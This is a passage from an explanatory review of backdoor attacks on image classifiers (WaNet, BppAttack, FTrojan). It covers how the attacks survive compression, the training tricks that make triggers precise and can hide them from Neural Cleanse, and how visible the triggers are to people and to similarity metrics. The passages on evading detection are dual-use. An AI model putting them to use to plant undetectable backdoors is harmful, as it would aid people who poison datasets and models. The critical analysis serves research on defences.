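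Compressing every incoming picture lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean ones. In *LADDER*'s comparison, the FTrojan network's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.53% to 89.22% at quality 90 and to 79.66% at quality 50.

### Compressing everything before training

Whoever hosts a poisoned dataset may compress all its images in the same way. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how effective attacks remain after this by compressing clean and poisoned images alike, then training ordinary classifiers on them. The poisoning rates matched those of the original attacks: 5% for FTrojan, 10% for WaNet and 20% for BppAttack.

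Their main codec, Mbt-2018, compresses and restores pictures with a neural network instead of fixed formulas. The table gives the all-to-one ASR on CIFAR-10 for four common network designs.

| Classifier | BppAttack | WaNet | FTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 44.17% | 77.58% | 12.53% |
| Pre-activation ResNet18 | 16.17% | 51.25% | 11.05% |
| SENet | 16.14% | 28.05% | 11.13% |
| MobileNetV2 | 13.07% | 16.74% | 10.71% |

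After compression, FTrojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 is close to chance for ten classes, so the trigger is nearly useless whichever network the victim trains. WaNet's result depends heavily on the network, so quoting either 77.58% or 16.74% alone would misrepresent how robust warping is.

The choice of codec matters much less. Li and colleagues repeated the test with JPEG, JPEG 2000, BPG (a format based on video compression) and two more learned codecs.

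| Classifier | Trigger | Lowest ASR, five other codecs | Highest ASR, five other codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | BppAttack | 43.73% | 48.27% |
| ResNet18 | WaNet | 73.29% | 78.32% |
| ResNet18 | FTrojan | 10.82% | 13.07% |
| MobileNetV2 | BppAttack | 12.97% | 18.34% |
| MobileNetV2 | WaNet | 14.12% | 17.37% |
| MobileNetV2 | FTrojan | 10.27% | 13.28% |

Where the backdoor partly survived, BA fell noticeably. ResNet18 had a BA of 84.72% with WaNet and 88.03% with BppAttack, against 93.57% without poisoning. A likely reason is that many poisoned images had become hard to tell from clean ones but kept their wrong labels, so the network was learning from mislabelled data. At BppAttack's poisoning rate, such images could make up as much as a fifth of the training set.

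On traffic signs with ResNet18, the ASRs were 42.25% for BppAttack, 72.32% for WaNet and 30.61% for FTrojan. On CelebA, they were 32.73% for BppAttack and 31.16% for FTrojan. These probably indicate a much weaker trigger effect than similar ASRs on traffic signs, because Duan and colleagues measured 28.08% on the same face task for operations that did not activate their backdoor at all. If the target class was the same, almost none of either trigger's effect remained.

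Attacks that keep the correct labels on poisoned images also did badly. Li and colleagues tested two on traffic signs and measured attack success rates of 10.04% for SAA and 17.27% for Narcissus.

### Why faint triggers disappear

A trigger that people can't see usually consists of small changes in fine detail, which compression discards to save space. Li and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell as they compressed more strongly. It also fell sharply when they removed the high frequencies from triggered test pictures without compressing them. The second result matters more because it shows that the trained networks were relying on those frequencies.

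BppAttack rounds pixel values to 32 levels, which changes a typical pixel by about 2.4 units. If the rounding errors are unrelated to one another, a typical DCT coefficient changes by about as much. JPEG at quality 90 has steps of up to about 24 for brightness and 20 for colour, so by this estimate it removes most of the changes at high frequencies. Dithering makes the trigger easier to remove because it deliberately moves the error towards high frequencies. Compression also shifts pixel values off the 32 levels.

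WaNet moves edges, and shifting an edge by half a pixel involves larger coefficients at lower frequencies. Li and colleagues therefore describe its deformation as less sensitive to compression, although compression still removes some of its fine detail.

A compression trigger fails for a different reason. The attack in *Everyone Can Attack* works because poisoned pictures have JPEG traces and clean ones don't. Once the host has compressed the whole dataset, every picture has these traces, and the only remaining difference is that the poisoned ones were compressed twice. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the ASR was 23.20% for that attack and 27.10% for the conditional attack.

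The second figure measures how a simplified version of Duan and colleagues' method performs as a data-only attack, so it is not a fair test of the full method. The full method trains the tables together with the classifier, which a person who only supplies data cannot do. Li and colleagues therefore used a fixed JPEG step instead.

Li and colleagues also built triggers that survive compression and tested whether a simple detector could find them. The detector takes the logarithm of each frequency's strength in a picture and uses a linear boundary to separate clean pictures from poisoned ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of poisoned pictures the detector catches and the share of clean pictures it lets through. Guessing gives 50%.

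When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector scored 58.7% on a version of FTrojan adapted to survive, and 71.0% and 86.9% on two versions of a new trigger. It did much worse on attacks it had not seen. A detector trained on one version of the new trigger scored 60.5% on the other and 52.5% on the adapted FTrojan.

Even 86.9% accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when few pictures are poisoned. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures are poisoned and the detector is equally accurate on poisoned and clean pictures. It would catch about 43 of the 50 but also flag about 124 clean pictures, so roughly three in four alarms would be false. That might be acceptable for deciding which pictures to inspect or whether to suspect a dataset, but the defender would first need examples of the right attack.

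### Fine-tuning on compressed pictures

Wang and colleagues tested BppAttack after fine-tuning on JPEG pictures, because someone who downloads a network might train it further on such pictures. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 86.52% after fine-tuning on 5,000 compressed pictures, a tenth of the number in the original training set.

They obtained this figure only by combining BppAttack with another team's method for making backdoors survive retraining. They do not report a result without that method, so the figure can't be credited to the colour-rounding trigger.

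The 86.52% result doesn't contradict the 44.17% that Li and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues' network had already learned the trigger from uncompressed pictures, in a training process the attacker controlled, and they describe compressing only the fine-tuning pictures. In the 2026 experiment, compression had damaged the trigger before the classifier ever saw it. Someone who poisons a public dataset is in the second situation, so the 86.52% doesn't show that their trigger would survive compression.

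## How is a classifier trained to respond to so small a change?

Besides mislabeling pictures, an attacker who controls training can add negative examples, which are altered pictures that keep their true labels. WaNet and BppAttack both do this to stop the network from learning an easier signal than the one the attacker intended. WaNet makes its negative examples by warping pictures differently from the trigger. BppAttack searches for small changes that fool the network, and adds a loss that compares pictures with one another.

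### The easy signal and the intended one

With ordinary poisoning, a classifier can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the triggered pictures from the clean ones, including features the attacker did not intend. For example, the sunset backdoor of Cheng and colleagues turned out to respond to a purple tint. A crude signal is a problem for the attacker because ordinary pictures may contain it by accident, and a defender who finds it can use it to expose the backdoor.

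Wang and colleagues intend their precision condition, f(x + R(x′)) = y, to rule out such signals. It requires the network to still classify x correctly when the residual added to it comes from another picture, x′. For colour rounding with d = 5, that residual changes x about as much as x's own residual would, by roughly 2.4 units per value, but it leaves most values between the 32 levels. The network therefore has to distinguish rounding from noise of the same strength.

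No network can meet the condition for every pair of pictures. For example, a plain grey card's value of 100 rounds to 98.7, which an image file stores as 99, and another card's value of 108 rounds to 106.9, stored as 107. Both cards have a stored residual of −1 everywhere, so the condition would require the network to classify the same picture in two different ways. The condition makes sense only for typical pairs of photographs.

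Wang and colleagues do not report how often residuals taken from other images activate their backdoor. The test is easy to run, and the result can be surprising. ISSBA's face classifier responded to noise made for a different image almost as often as to noise made for the image itself.

### WaNet's noise mode

Nguyen and Tran faced the same problem a year earlier. Their solution, the noise mode, assigns each training picture at random to one of three treatments:

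- With probability 0.7, the picture and its label stay as they are.
- With probability 0.1, the picture gets the secret warp M and the attacker's label.
- With probability 0.2, the picture gets the warp M plus a random shift at every pixel, and keeps its true label.

The random shifts are as large as the warp itself. Numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 have an average size of half a pixel, which is also the average size of the shifts at M's control points. But M changes smoothly across the picture, while the added shifts differ from one pixel to the next. Suppose M tells the pixels in columns 12 and 13 to take their values from half a pixel to the right, at 12.5 and 13.5. If the random shifts are +0.7 and −0.6, the two pixels take their values from 13.2 and 12.9 instead, and the content changes order. (Nguyen and Tran's text calls this noise Gaussian, but their equation draws it evenly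 from −1 to 1. A Gaussian would occasionally produce much larger shifts.)

A small calculation shows why these pictures discourage the easy signal. Of 1,000 training pictures, about 100 get the correct warp and 200 the jittered one. Suppose that the network can tell only that someone has warped a picture, and not how. One third of the warped pictures have the attacker's label, so the best the network can do is to give that label a probability of 1/3 and the true class 2/3. Its average loss on the warped pictures is then

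(1/3) · ln 3 + (2/3) · ln 1.5 = 0.64

and its top answer is always the true class, so the attack fails. Without the 200 jittered pictures, the same crude signal would separate the two groups perfectly and bring the loss close to zero. The noise mode thus gives the network a reason to look for something more specific.

Nguyen and Tran first describe the negative examples as pictures with any warping field other than M, but then say that adding noise to M makes training more effective. This is plausible, because a network could easily tell a completely different field from M by a single large bend. However, all the negative examples are rough and the triggered pictures are smooth, so a network could partly rely on roughness instead of learning M's particular bends. The random rotations used in training also move pictures smoothly, but they do not bend them.

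The next table compares accuracy on clean pictures with accuracy on jittered ones.

| Dataset | Clean, all-to-one | Jittered, all-to-one | Clean, all-to-all | Jittered, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 98.20% | 99.44% | 94.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 93.55% | 94.43% | 91.47% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.01% | 99.39% | 98.96% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 76.74% | 78.73% | 76.12% |

In the all-to-one attack on MNIST, the jittered warp set off the backdoor in at most 1.8% of pictures, not counting those already in the target class. In the all-to-all attack, accuracy on jittered digits is about 4 points lower. Both attacks use the same kind of jitter, so the difference can't be due to the digits being harder to read. The all-to-all network probably confuses the trigger warp with the jittered one more often. Its ASR is 95.90%, 3.5 points below its clean accuracy, which fits that explanation.

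### What the network learned without it

Nguyen and Tran also trained networks without the noise mode. BA and ASR were similar, so neither measure would have revealed a problem. They found it with Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign any picture to that class. Neural Cleanse flags a network as suspicious if one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, as measured by an anomaly index with a threshold of 2.

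The target class on CIFAR-10 was "airplane". For a clean network, the search produced a large pattern shaped like an airplane. For the network trained without the noise mode, it produced only a few scattered points, and the anomaly index exceeded the threshold. With the noise mode, the pattern resembled the clean network's. The same contrast appeared on MNIST and GTSRB, and with a second target class. Nguyen and Tran left out CelebA because even a clean network's patterns there were too small and sparse to interpret.

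They conclude that the network without the noise mode had memorised pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, but don't say which ones. One candidate is uneven blur. Resampling averages neighbouring pixels where M shifts the picture by half a pixel, but leaves the picture sharp where the shift is close to zero. Since M is fixed, the sharp and blurred spots are in the same places in every triggered picture, except when random cropping and rotation move them.

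The scattered points are good evidence that the network had an unintended shortcut to "airplane", but weaker evidence about how it recognised warped pictures, because a network can respond to both the points and the warp. A more direct test would give the network trained without the noise mode pictures with jittered warps and count how often the backdoor activates. Nguyen and Tran do not report this count, so the size of the improvement in precision is unknown.

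### A loss that compares pictures

Wang and colleagues changed the training procedure because of the convergence problem and because, they say, ordinary training produces an imprecise trigger that a defender can partly reconstruct. Their contrastive adversarial training combines two existing techniques.

The contrastive part comes from *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, a 2020 paper by Prannay Khosla and colleagues. Cross-entropy looks at one picture at a time and asks how much probability its label received. The supervised contrastive loss compares the pictures in a batch. The network turns each picture i into a list of numbers z_i, scaled to length 1, and the product z_i · z_j measures how similar two pictures look to the network, from −1 to 1. The loss for picture i is

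L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ_p log( exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) )

Here P(i) is the set of other pictures in the batch with the same label as i, and the first sum runs over its members p. The second sum runs over every picture a in the batch except i. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is low when a picture is close to those that share its label and far from the rest.

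In this example, a batch has four pictures and the attacker's target class is "chicken". Picture i is a dog with the trigger, labelled "chicken". The others are a clean chicken, a clean dog, and a dog with a small misleading change that is still labelled "dog". Only the clean chicken shares picture i's label. The similarities below are invented, and τ is 0.5.

| State of the network | Similarity to clean chicken | Similarity to clean dog | Similarity to altered dog | Loss for picture i |
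|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.05 |
| Treats both altered dogs as chickens | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Treats only the triggered dog as a chicken | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the clean chicken contributes exp(0.4) = 1.49 to a total of 1.49 + 6.05 + 4.06 = 11.60, and −log(1.49/11.60) is 2.05. The second row shows the imprecise backdoor, where the network has learned to move the triggered dog towards the chickens but moves the other altered dog there too. If the other altered dog were not in the batch, the loss here would be 0.18, and training would do little to correct the error. With that dog included, the loss is 0.79 and falls to 0.37 once the network learns to tell the two changes apart.

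### Pictures that fool the network

The altered dog is an adversarial example, a picture with an adversarial perturbation. Wang and colleagues make theirs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in repeated small steps:

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k − α · sign(g_k) )

The gradient g_k indicates, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the loss for the target label. PGD moves every value by a step α in the direction that decreases this loss, making the target label more probable. The projection Π then keeps each value within ε of the original and within the range from 0 to 255. With α = 1.5 and ε = 4, a pixel value of 100 that PGD keeps raising goes to 101.5, then to 103, and then to 104, where it stops.

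A PGD search can reverse a classifier's answer with changes no larger than those of colour rounding. A very simple classifier might choose between "dog" and "chicken" by adding up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. If PGD moves every value by 2.4 units in the direction that favours the other answer, the score changes by 3,072 × 2.4 × 0.001, or about 7.4, which reverses the answer. Rounding also changes a typical value by about 2.4 units and looks equally faint to an untrained observer, but its errors are unrelated to the weights and mostly cancel out, so it typically changes the score by only √3,072 × 2.4 × 0.001, or about 0.13.

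This is why adversarial examples make useful negative examples for the attacker. They contain faint changes that currently push the network towards predicting "chicken", but they are labelled "dog". As the network learns to ignore these changes, it loses its easiest ways of predicting the target class, and Wang and colleagues expect it to rely on quantisation and dithering instead.

However, an adversarial change differs from a residual taken from another image, so the training does not enforce the precision condition directly. A more direct negative example would be x + R(x′) with the label y, much as WaNet's noise mode uses a corrupted version of its own trigger. This would need no search, because the attacker already computes the residuals.

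Wang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and another with their method, then ran Neural Cleanse on both. The anomaly index was above 2 for the ordinary network and below 2 for the one trained with their method. The networks differed in both the loss and the negative examples, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. There was only one network of each kind, so the results also give little evidence of how much the index varies from run to run.

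Another difficulty with treating this result as proof of a precise trigger is that Neural Cleanse, much like PGD, searches for a small change that leads to the target class. A network that has learned to resist small changes towards "chicken" will require a larger patch for "chicken", whatever it has learned about colour levels. In an all-to-one attack, the negative examples all target the class that Neural Cleanse would otherwise flag, so they may hide the backdoor from this defence without making the trigger more precise.

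### What the description leaves out

The paper does not give enough detail to repeat the training exactly. It omits the temperature τ, the step size α, the limit ε, the number of PGD steps, the share of the pictures that serve as negative examples, and how often the attacker recomputes those examples as the network changes. It also does not explain how the attacker combines the contrastive loss with training the classifier's final layer. Khosla and colleagues trained the features first and then a final layer with cross-entropy, but an attacker could instead add the two losses together, and their relative weight would then matter.

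The limit ε matters most because it could put the two parts of the training in conflict. Dithering with d = 5 moves no value by more than 8.2 units. If ε is at least that large, the triggered picture lies within the region PGD searches, so PGD could in principle find the trigger, and the network could then learn to ignore it. PGD is unlikely to produce exactly the right levels, but with a large ε it might still produce something similar.

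The reported running time suggests that the PGD search was used sparingly. Training took 19% longer than normal, and one PGD step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step on the same picture. Even if all the extra time went into the search, it would cover only about ten steps for one picture in fifty. The small loss of accuracy also suggests sparing use, since heavy adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean pictures by several points.

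The public software's documentation does not fill these gaps. Wang and colleagues say they adapted their code from WaNet's, and their example command sets only the dataset, attack type and number of colour levels. The documentation for BackdoorBench's version names contrastive adversarial training as a step and lists a "negative sample ratio", but does not define a negative sample. The ratio could apply equally to adversarial examples, borrowed residuals or a noise mode. The documentation also lists no setting for the size of the adversarial change or for the temperature, although these could be fixed inside the code. Anyone reproducing BppAttack would need to check how the code makes the negative samples before assuming that it follows the paper.

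### How well the attacks work

Wang and colleagues compare the two attacks on all four datasets. In the all-to-one attack, the results were as follows.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a backdoor | 99.67% | 94.88% | 99.31% | 79.14% |
| BA, WaNet | 99.52% | 94.15% | 98.97% | 78.99% |
| BA, BppAttack | 99.36% | 94.54% | 99.25% | 79.06% |
| ASR, WaNet | 99.86% | 99.55% | 98.78% | 99.33% |
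| ASR, BppAttack | 99.79% | 99.91% | 99.96% | 99.99% |

In the all-to-all attack, they were:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a backdoor | 99.67% | 94.88% | 99.52% | 79.14% |
| BA, WaNet | 99.44% | 94.43% | 99.39% | 78.73% |
| BA, BppAttack | 99.25% | 94.73% | 99.46% | 78.84% |
| ASR, WaNet | 95.90% | 93.36% | 98.31% | 78.58% |
| ASR, BppAttack | 98.46% | 94.32% | 99.29% | 78.72% |

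Both attacks work. BppAttack's all-to-all attack success rate is within one percentage point of its benign accuracy on every dataset, so the network shifts the label of almost every triggered image it would otherwise classify correctly.

The ranking of the two attacks is less certain. Wang and colleagues write that BppAttack has the higher BA and ASR in the all-to-one attack, but on MNIST both are slightly lower than WaNet's. The differences in BA are also too small to mean much. The clean GTSRB model's accuracy is 99.31% in one table and 99.52% in the other, although the type of attack doesn't affect a clean model. That 0.21-point gap is larger than BppAttack's loss of accuracy on GTSRB in either table.

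WaNet's figures match those in Nguyen and Tran's paper to the second decimal place on all four datasets, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them. The tables therefore compare attacks that differ in both trigger and training procedure. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues also used their own procedure to train with WaNet's trigger.

| Dataset | Trigger | Training procedure | BA | ASR |
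|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Warping | Nguyen and Tran's | 94.15% | 99.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Warping | Wang and colleagues' | 94.06% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour rounding | Wang and colleagues' | 94.54% | 99.91% |
| GTSRB | Warping | Nguyen and Tran's | 98.97% | 98.78% |
| GTSRB | Warping | Wang and colleagues' | 98.45% | 98.52% |
| GTSRB | Colour rounding | Wang and colleagues' | 99.25% | 99.96% |

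With the same training, colour rounding failed on about 9 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and warping on about 65. The 0.56-point difference is probably real, because it is more than twice the ±0.21 spread that Nguyen and Tran measured across eight warping fields. It matters little in practice, since either backdoor works almost every time. Contrastive adversarial training did not help WaNet, whose BA and ASR both fell slightly, so it is not a general way to strengthen faint triggers, or at least it is no better than the noise mode for warping.

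The GTSRB comparison has another flaw. Wang and colleagues say they used ResNet18 for it, but BppAttack's two figures are identical to those from their main experiment, which used Pre-activation ResNet18. Either the description is wrong or they reused results from a different network.

The all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 also worked on four other networks, MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNeXt29 and DenseNet121, with an ASR of at least 99.97% and BA at most 0.42 points below the clean model's. On 200 classes of ImageNet, the ASR was 99.78% and BA was 85.76%, against 85.83% for a clean model, so the attack is not limited to very small images.

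All four of those additional networks have shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. In their benchmark of 20 attacks, Wu and colleagues found that ISSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally had a lower ASR on VGG19-BN, which has no shortcuts, than on two networks that have them. They suggest that shortcuts amplify the trigger's signal, but they present this as a preliminary observation, and the networks also differ in other ways. A network can learn the trigger without shortcuts, at least on easy pictures, since the small network that Wang and colleagues used for MNIST has none and reached 99.79%.

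### Does cross-entropy really struggle?

Wang and colleagues give no figures for their claim that cross-entropy has trouble converging on such small changes. They could test it by training with cross-entropy alone, keeping the trigger, the network and the number of poisoned pictures the same, and reporting the ASR. They trained a network in the ordinary way for their Neural Cleanse test, but report only its anomaly index.

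That index is hard to reconcile with the claim. Neural Cleanse found an unusually small patch for the ordinary network, which suggests that the network had learned some shortcut to the target class. A network that had learned nothing from the poisoned pictures should have looked clean. The ordinary network may have learned the backdoor imprecisely, but that would not be a failure to converge.

A small change does not in itself prevent a classifier from learning a trigger. FTrojan's red-green-blue variant and LIRA both change pictures less than dithered rounding does, yet FTrojan needed only ordinary training on poisoned data, and LIRA used only cross-entropy losses. Both had advantages over colour rounding, however, because FTrojan adds the same pattern to every picture and LIRA's generator adapts its noise to the classifier. The experiment on compressed datasets is more direct evidence because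 it used the rounding trigger itself. An ordinary ResNet18 still learned the trigger well enough for an ASR of 44.17% after compression had damaged it, although a fifth of the training pictures carried it.

Wu and colleagues' measurements of learning speed support a milder version of the claim. On CIFAR-10, they tracked the loss separately for clean and poisoned pictures. The loss on poisoned pictures usually fell faster, because they all have the same label and so push the network's parameters in similar directions. It fell more slowly when the trigger was weaker or when fewer pictures carried it. The network learned BadNets' small patch more slowly than the clean classes but still ended with a high ASR. Wu and colleagues think it learned the patch slowly because random cropping and similar changes during training often damaged it. The measurements cover blending, stripes and patches, not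 colour rounding, but they show that an attack can succeed even when the network learns the trigger slowly at first.

In tests of BackdoorBench's version of BppAttack, the ASR rose as the bit depth was reduced from 7 to 3, which agrees with the drop at d = 7 in the original paper. This confirms that a fainter version of the trigger is harder to learn. The tests don't isolate the effect of cross-entropy, because this version also includes the contrastive adversarial training.

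*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* comes closer to the missing experiment. Its baseline uses the same 32 levels per channel with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but doesn't control training as BppAttack does. However, it keeps the true labels on the poisoned pictures, which makes any trigger harder to learn. A low ASR could therefore come from the labels as easily as from the lack of control over training.

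## How visible are the altered images?

Researchers measure how visible a trigger is by asking people to pick out the altered pictures, or by calculating how much each altered picture differs from its original. Colour rounding scores best on both measures. However, the only evidence from people is a small test run by the method's inventors, and the calculated differences often don't match what people notice.

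### A test with traffic signs

Nguyen and Tran picked 25 traffic signs at random from GTSRB, added a trigger to a copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained to 40 people how the attack works and what its pictures look like, then asked whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per trigger. They call the share of wrong answers the fooling rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the test and added BppAttack.

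| Trigger | Study | Wrong on triggered pictures | Wrong on clean pictures | Wrong on all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Nguyen and Tran | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Patch | Wang and colleagues | 4.2% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Blend | Nguyen and Tran | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Blend | Wang and colleagues | 2.3% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Stripes (SIG) | Nguyen and Tran | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Stripes (SIG) | Wang and colleagues | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
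| Reflections (ReFool) | Nguyen and Tran | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Reflections (ReFool) | Wang and colleagues | 5.2% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| Warping (WaNet) | Nguyen and Tran | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Warping (WaNet) | Wang and colleagues | 42.0% | 21.8% | 30.9% |
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | Wang and colleagues | 50.7% | 48.1% | 49.4% |

(The later study's 30.9% for WaNet may be a slip, since the average of 42.0% and 21.8% is 31.9%.)

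Half of the pictures are altered, so a 50% error rate across all of them is no better than guessing. Someone who cannot see the trigger and calls a share p of the pictures altered will be wrong about p of the clean pictures and 1 − p of the altered ones, which averages to 50% for any p.

The error rate expected from guessing on triggered pictures alone depends on how often the guesser calls a picture altered. In Nguyen and Tran's test, participants missed 38.6% of the warped pictures and called 17.4% of the clean ones altered. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% as "not far away" from the 50% of random selection, but someone who called pictures altered at random 17.4% of the time would have missed 82.6% of the warped ones.

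In the first study, people called 61.4% of WaNet's warped pictures altered, and 17.4% of clean ones. In the second, the shares were 58.0% and 21.8%. For BppAttack, which rounds colours, they were 49.3% and 48.1%. People who knew what to look for could therefore often see the warping, but they could hardly see the colour rounding.

Two of the warped signs that people most often identified as altered were a slightly misshapen round sign and one with a slightly curved right edge. Traffic signs are a hard test for warping because people know what shape they should have. A similar warp would probably be less noticeable in an image of a frog.

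### How far to trust the result

The 2,000 answers are not independent, because 40 people judged 50 pictures each and the pictures came from only 25 originals. The margin of error for the 49.4% is therefore probably larger than the roughly 2 percentage points that independent answers would give. Neither paper breaks the answers down by sign or by person. The gap of almost 20 points between BppAttack and WaNet is probably too large to be due to chance, but it was measured only on traffic signs.

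The signs are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and neither paper states how large they appeared on the screen. The 49.4% is therefore weak evidence about large photographs with smooth gradients, where Denes and colleagues' viewers noticed banding at bit depths higher than the five bits BppAttack uses.

Participants judged each picture without a labelled original beside it. But the 50 pictures included both versions of every sign, so someone who noticed the pairs could have compared them. The papers don't report whether participants could look back at earlier pictures.

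In both studies, the researchers tested their own attack and wrote the participants' instructions. A hint such as "look for curved edges" is easier to act on than "look for slightly fewer colours". Neither paper reproduces the instructions, so readers cannot tell whether the hints were equally helpful.

An error rate near 50% can also come from people who aren't paying attention. For *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) first tried to run a visibility study with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers called pairs of pictures "different" about half the time, whether they were identical or had nothing in common. Inattention is an unlikely explanation for BppAttack's result, because people in that study made few mistakes about patches and stripes. But Wang and colleagues do not say whether the same 40 people judged every trigger.

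Later studies used different visibility tests. *Megatron* (2024) showed volunteers a clean and a poisoned picture side by side, in random order, and asked which was malicious. For about half of the pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were right. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) asked 20 people to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five. They failed 80.2% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing. A fooling rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the test was designed. In both papers, the researchers again tested triggers they had invented themselves, and these used neither warping nor colour rounding.

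### An independent test of warping

After giving up on Mechanical Turk, Liu and colleagues sent questionnaires to computer science students at three institutions. They collected 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements, covering 20 attacks and six datasets. The attacks included WaNet but not BppAttack.

| What the students saw | WaNet pictures flagged | Unaltered pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original next to the suspect picture | 28.5% | 5.2% |
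| Three clean examples from the same dataset, then the suspect picture | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Only the suspect picture | 32.6% | 23.7% |

Students missed the warping more than 70% of the time, even with the original image next to the warped one. Without the original, they flagged warped images only 5 to 9 percentage points more often than clean ones. In Nguyen and Tran's study, that difference was 44 points.

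One likely reason is that Nguyen and Tran had told people about the warping. The students saw a random mix of attacks, and Liu and colleagues do not mention telling them what to look for. The pictures also differed, since the questionnaires included ImageNet photographs, on which warping was harder to see. The same warping can also be harder for networks to learn in images of that size, and Liu and colleagues report no attack success rates.

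Without reference pictures, students wrongly flagged 48.8% of the clean pictures in MNIST-M, a set of digits on coloured backgrounds, but less than 5.5% of those from ImageNet. Many tiny pictures look blurred or unnatural even when unaltered, so a trigger is easier to hide among them.

A trigger that is obvious next to the original image can also look ordinary by itself. Students noticed the Instagram filter Nashville 98.6% of the time when they could see the original, but only 33% to 39% when they couldn't. People who check incoming photos usually don't have the originals, so they may miss an ordinary-looking filter. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* goes further by adding a visible object, such as a red flower in a photograph of a dog. A vision-language model then checks whether the object fits the background.

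The students typically spent 91 seconds on 20 pairs, or about 4.6 seconds per pair. At that speed, checking the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 against their originals would take about 63 hours.

How much invisibility helps also depends on the attack. With WaNet and BppAttack, the customer never sees the poisoned training pictures, so the trigger has to go unnoticed only when the attacker uses it. In a data-only attack that changes labels, an invisible trigger doesn't hide the wrong labels.

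### Measuring the change by formula

Most papers report similarity scores instead of tests with people, or alongside them. Four measures are especially common, and each misses something different.

The mean squared error (MSE), which PSNR expresses in decibels, does not depend on where the changes are or whether they form a pattern. A one-pixel shift can therefore produce a large MSE even though the picture looks the same.

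The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels changed. It is ten times as large for one pixel that is 200 units too bright as for a whole sky that is 20 units too bright.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures and averages the results. For one window, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ( (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂) )

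*3S-Attack* defines μ as the average brightness, σ² as the variance (a measure of contrast) and σ_xy as the covariance, which is high when the same parts are bright in both windows. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. Because SSIM is an average over windows, it can stay high despite a small but obvious mark. It can also penalise faint grain in flat areas too heavily. If dithering turns an even grey into a mix of two levels 8 units apart, the window's score can fall to about 0.78 with the usual constants, although a viewer would hardly see the difference.

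Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a network that someone has already trained, and compares the features it extracts. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives the distance as

d(y, y₀) = Σ_l (1/(H_l W_l)) Σ_h,w w_l · ‖ŷ_hw − ŷ₀,hw‖²

At each layer l, the formula squares the difference between the two pictures' features at every position, applies the weights w_l, and averages over the H_l × W_l positions. It then adds up the results across layers. Identical pictures score 0. The score depends on which network is used, and that network's features may not capture differences a person would see. The scale also has no natural cut-off below which a change is invisible.

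### A patch, a bend and a rounded picture

These measures can rank the same triggers differently, as a simple example shows. A grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels has the value 60 in its left half and 180 in its right half. The patch is a white 2-by-2 square in a dark corner. The bend moves the central edge by half a pixel, which changes one column from 60 to 120. Colour rounding with d = 5 turns 60 into 57.6 and 180 into 181.0. For simplicity, the SSIM column uses 16 separate windows of 8 by 8 pixels.

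| Trigger | Pixels changed | Largest change | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4 | 195 | 148.5 | 0.94 |
| Bend | 32 | 60 | 112.5 | 0.78 |
| Colour rounding | 1,024 | 2.4 | 3.4 | above 0.99 |

Rounding alters the image most by number of changed pixels, because it changes every pixel, but least by the other three measures. The order of the patch and the bend also depends on the measure. The bend has the lower MSE because squaring gives more weight to the patch's large changes. The patch, a white square that most people would notice first, scores better on SSIM because it degrades only one window, while the bend affects four.

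### Do the formulas agree with people?

Liu and colleagues compared 24 such measures with their students' answers. They ranked the attacks by each measure and by how often students detected them, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlations without their signs.

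| Measure | Original shown | Clean examples shown | Suspect picture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
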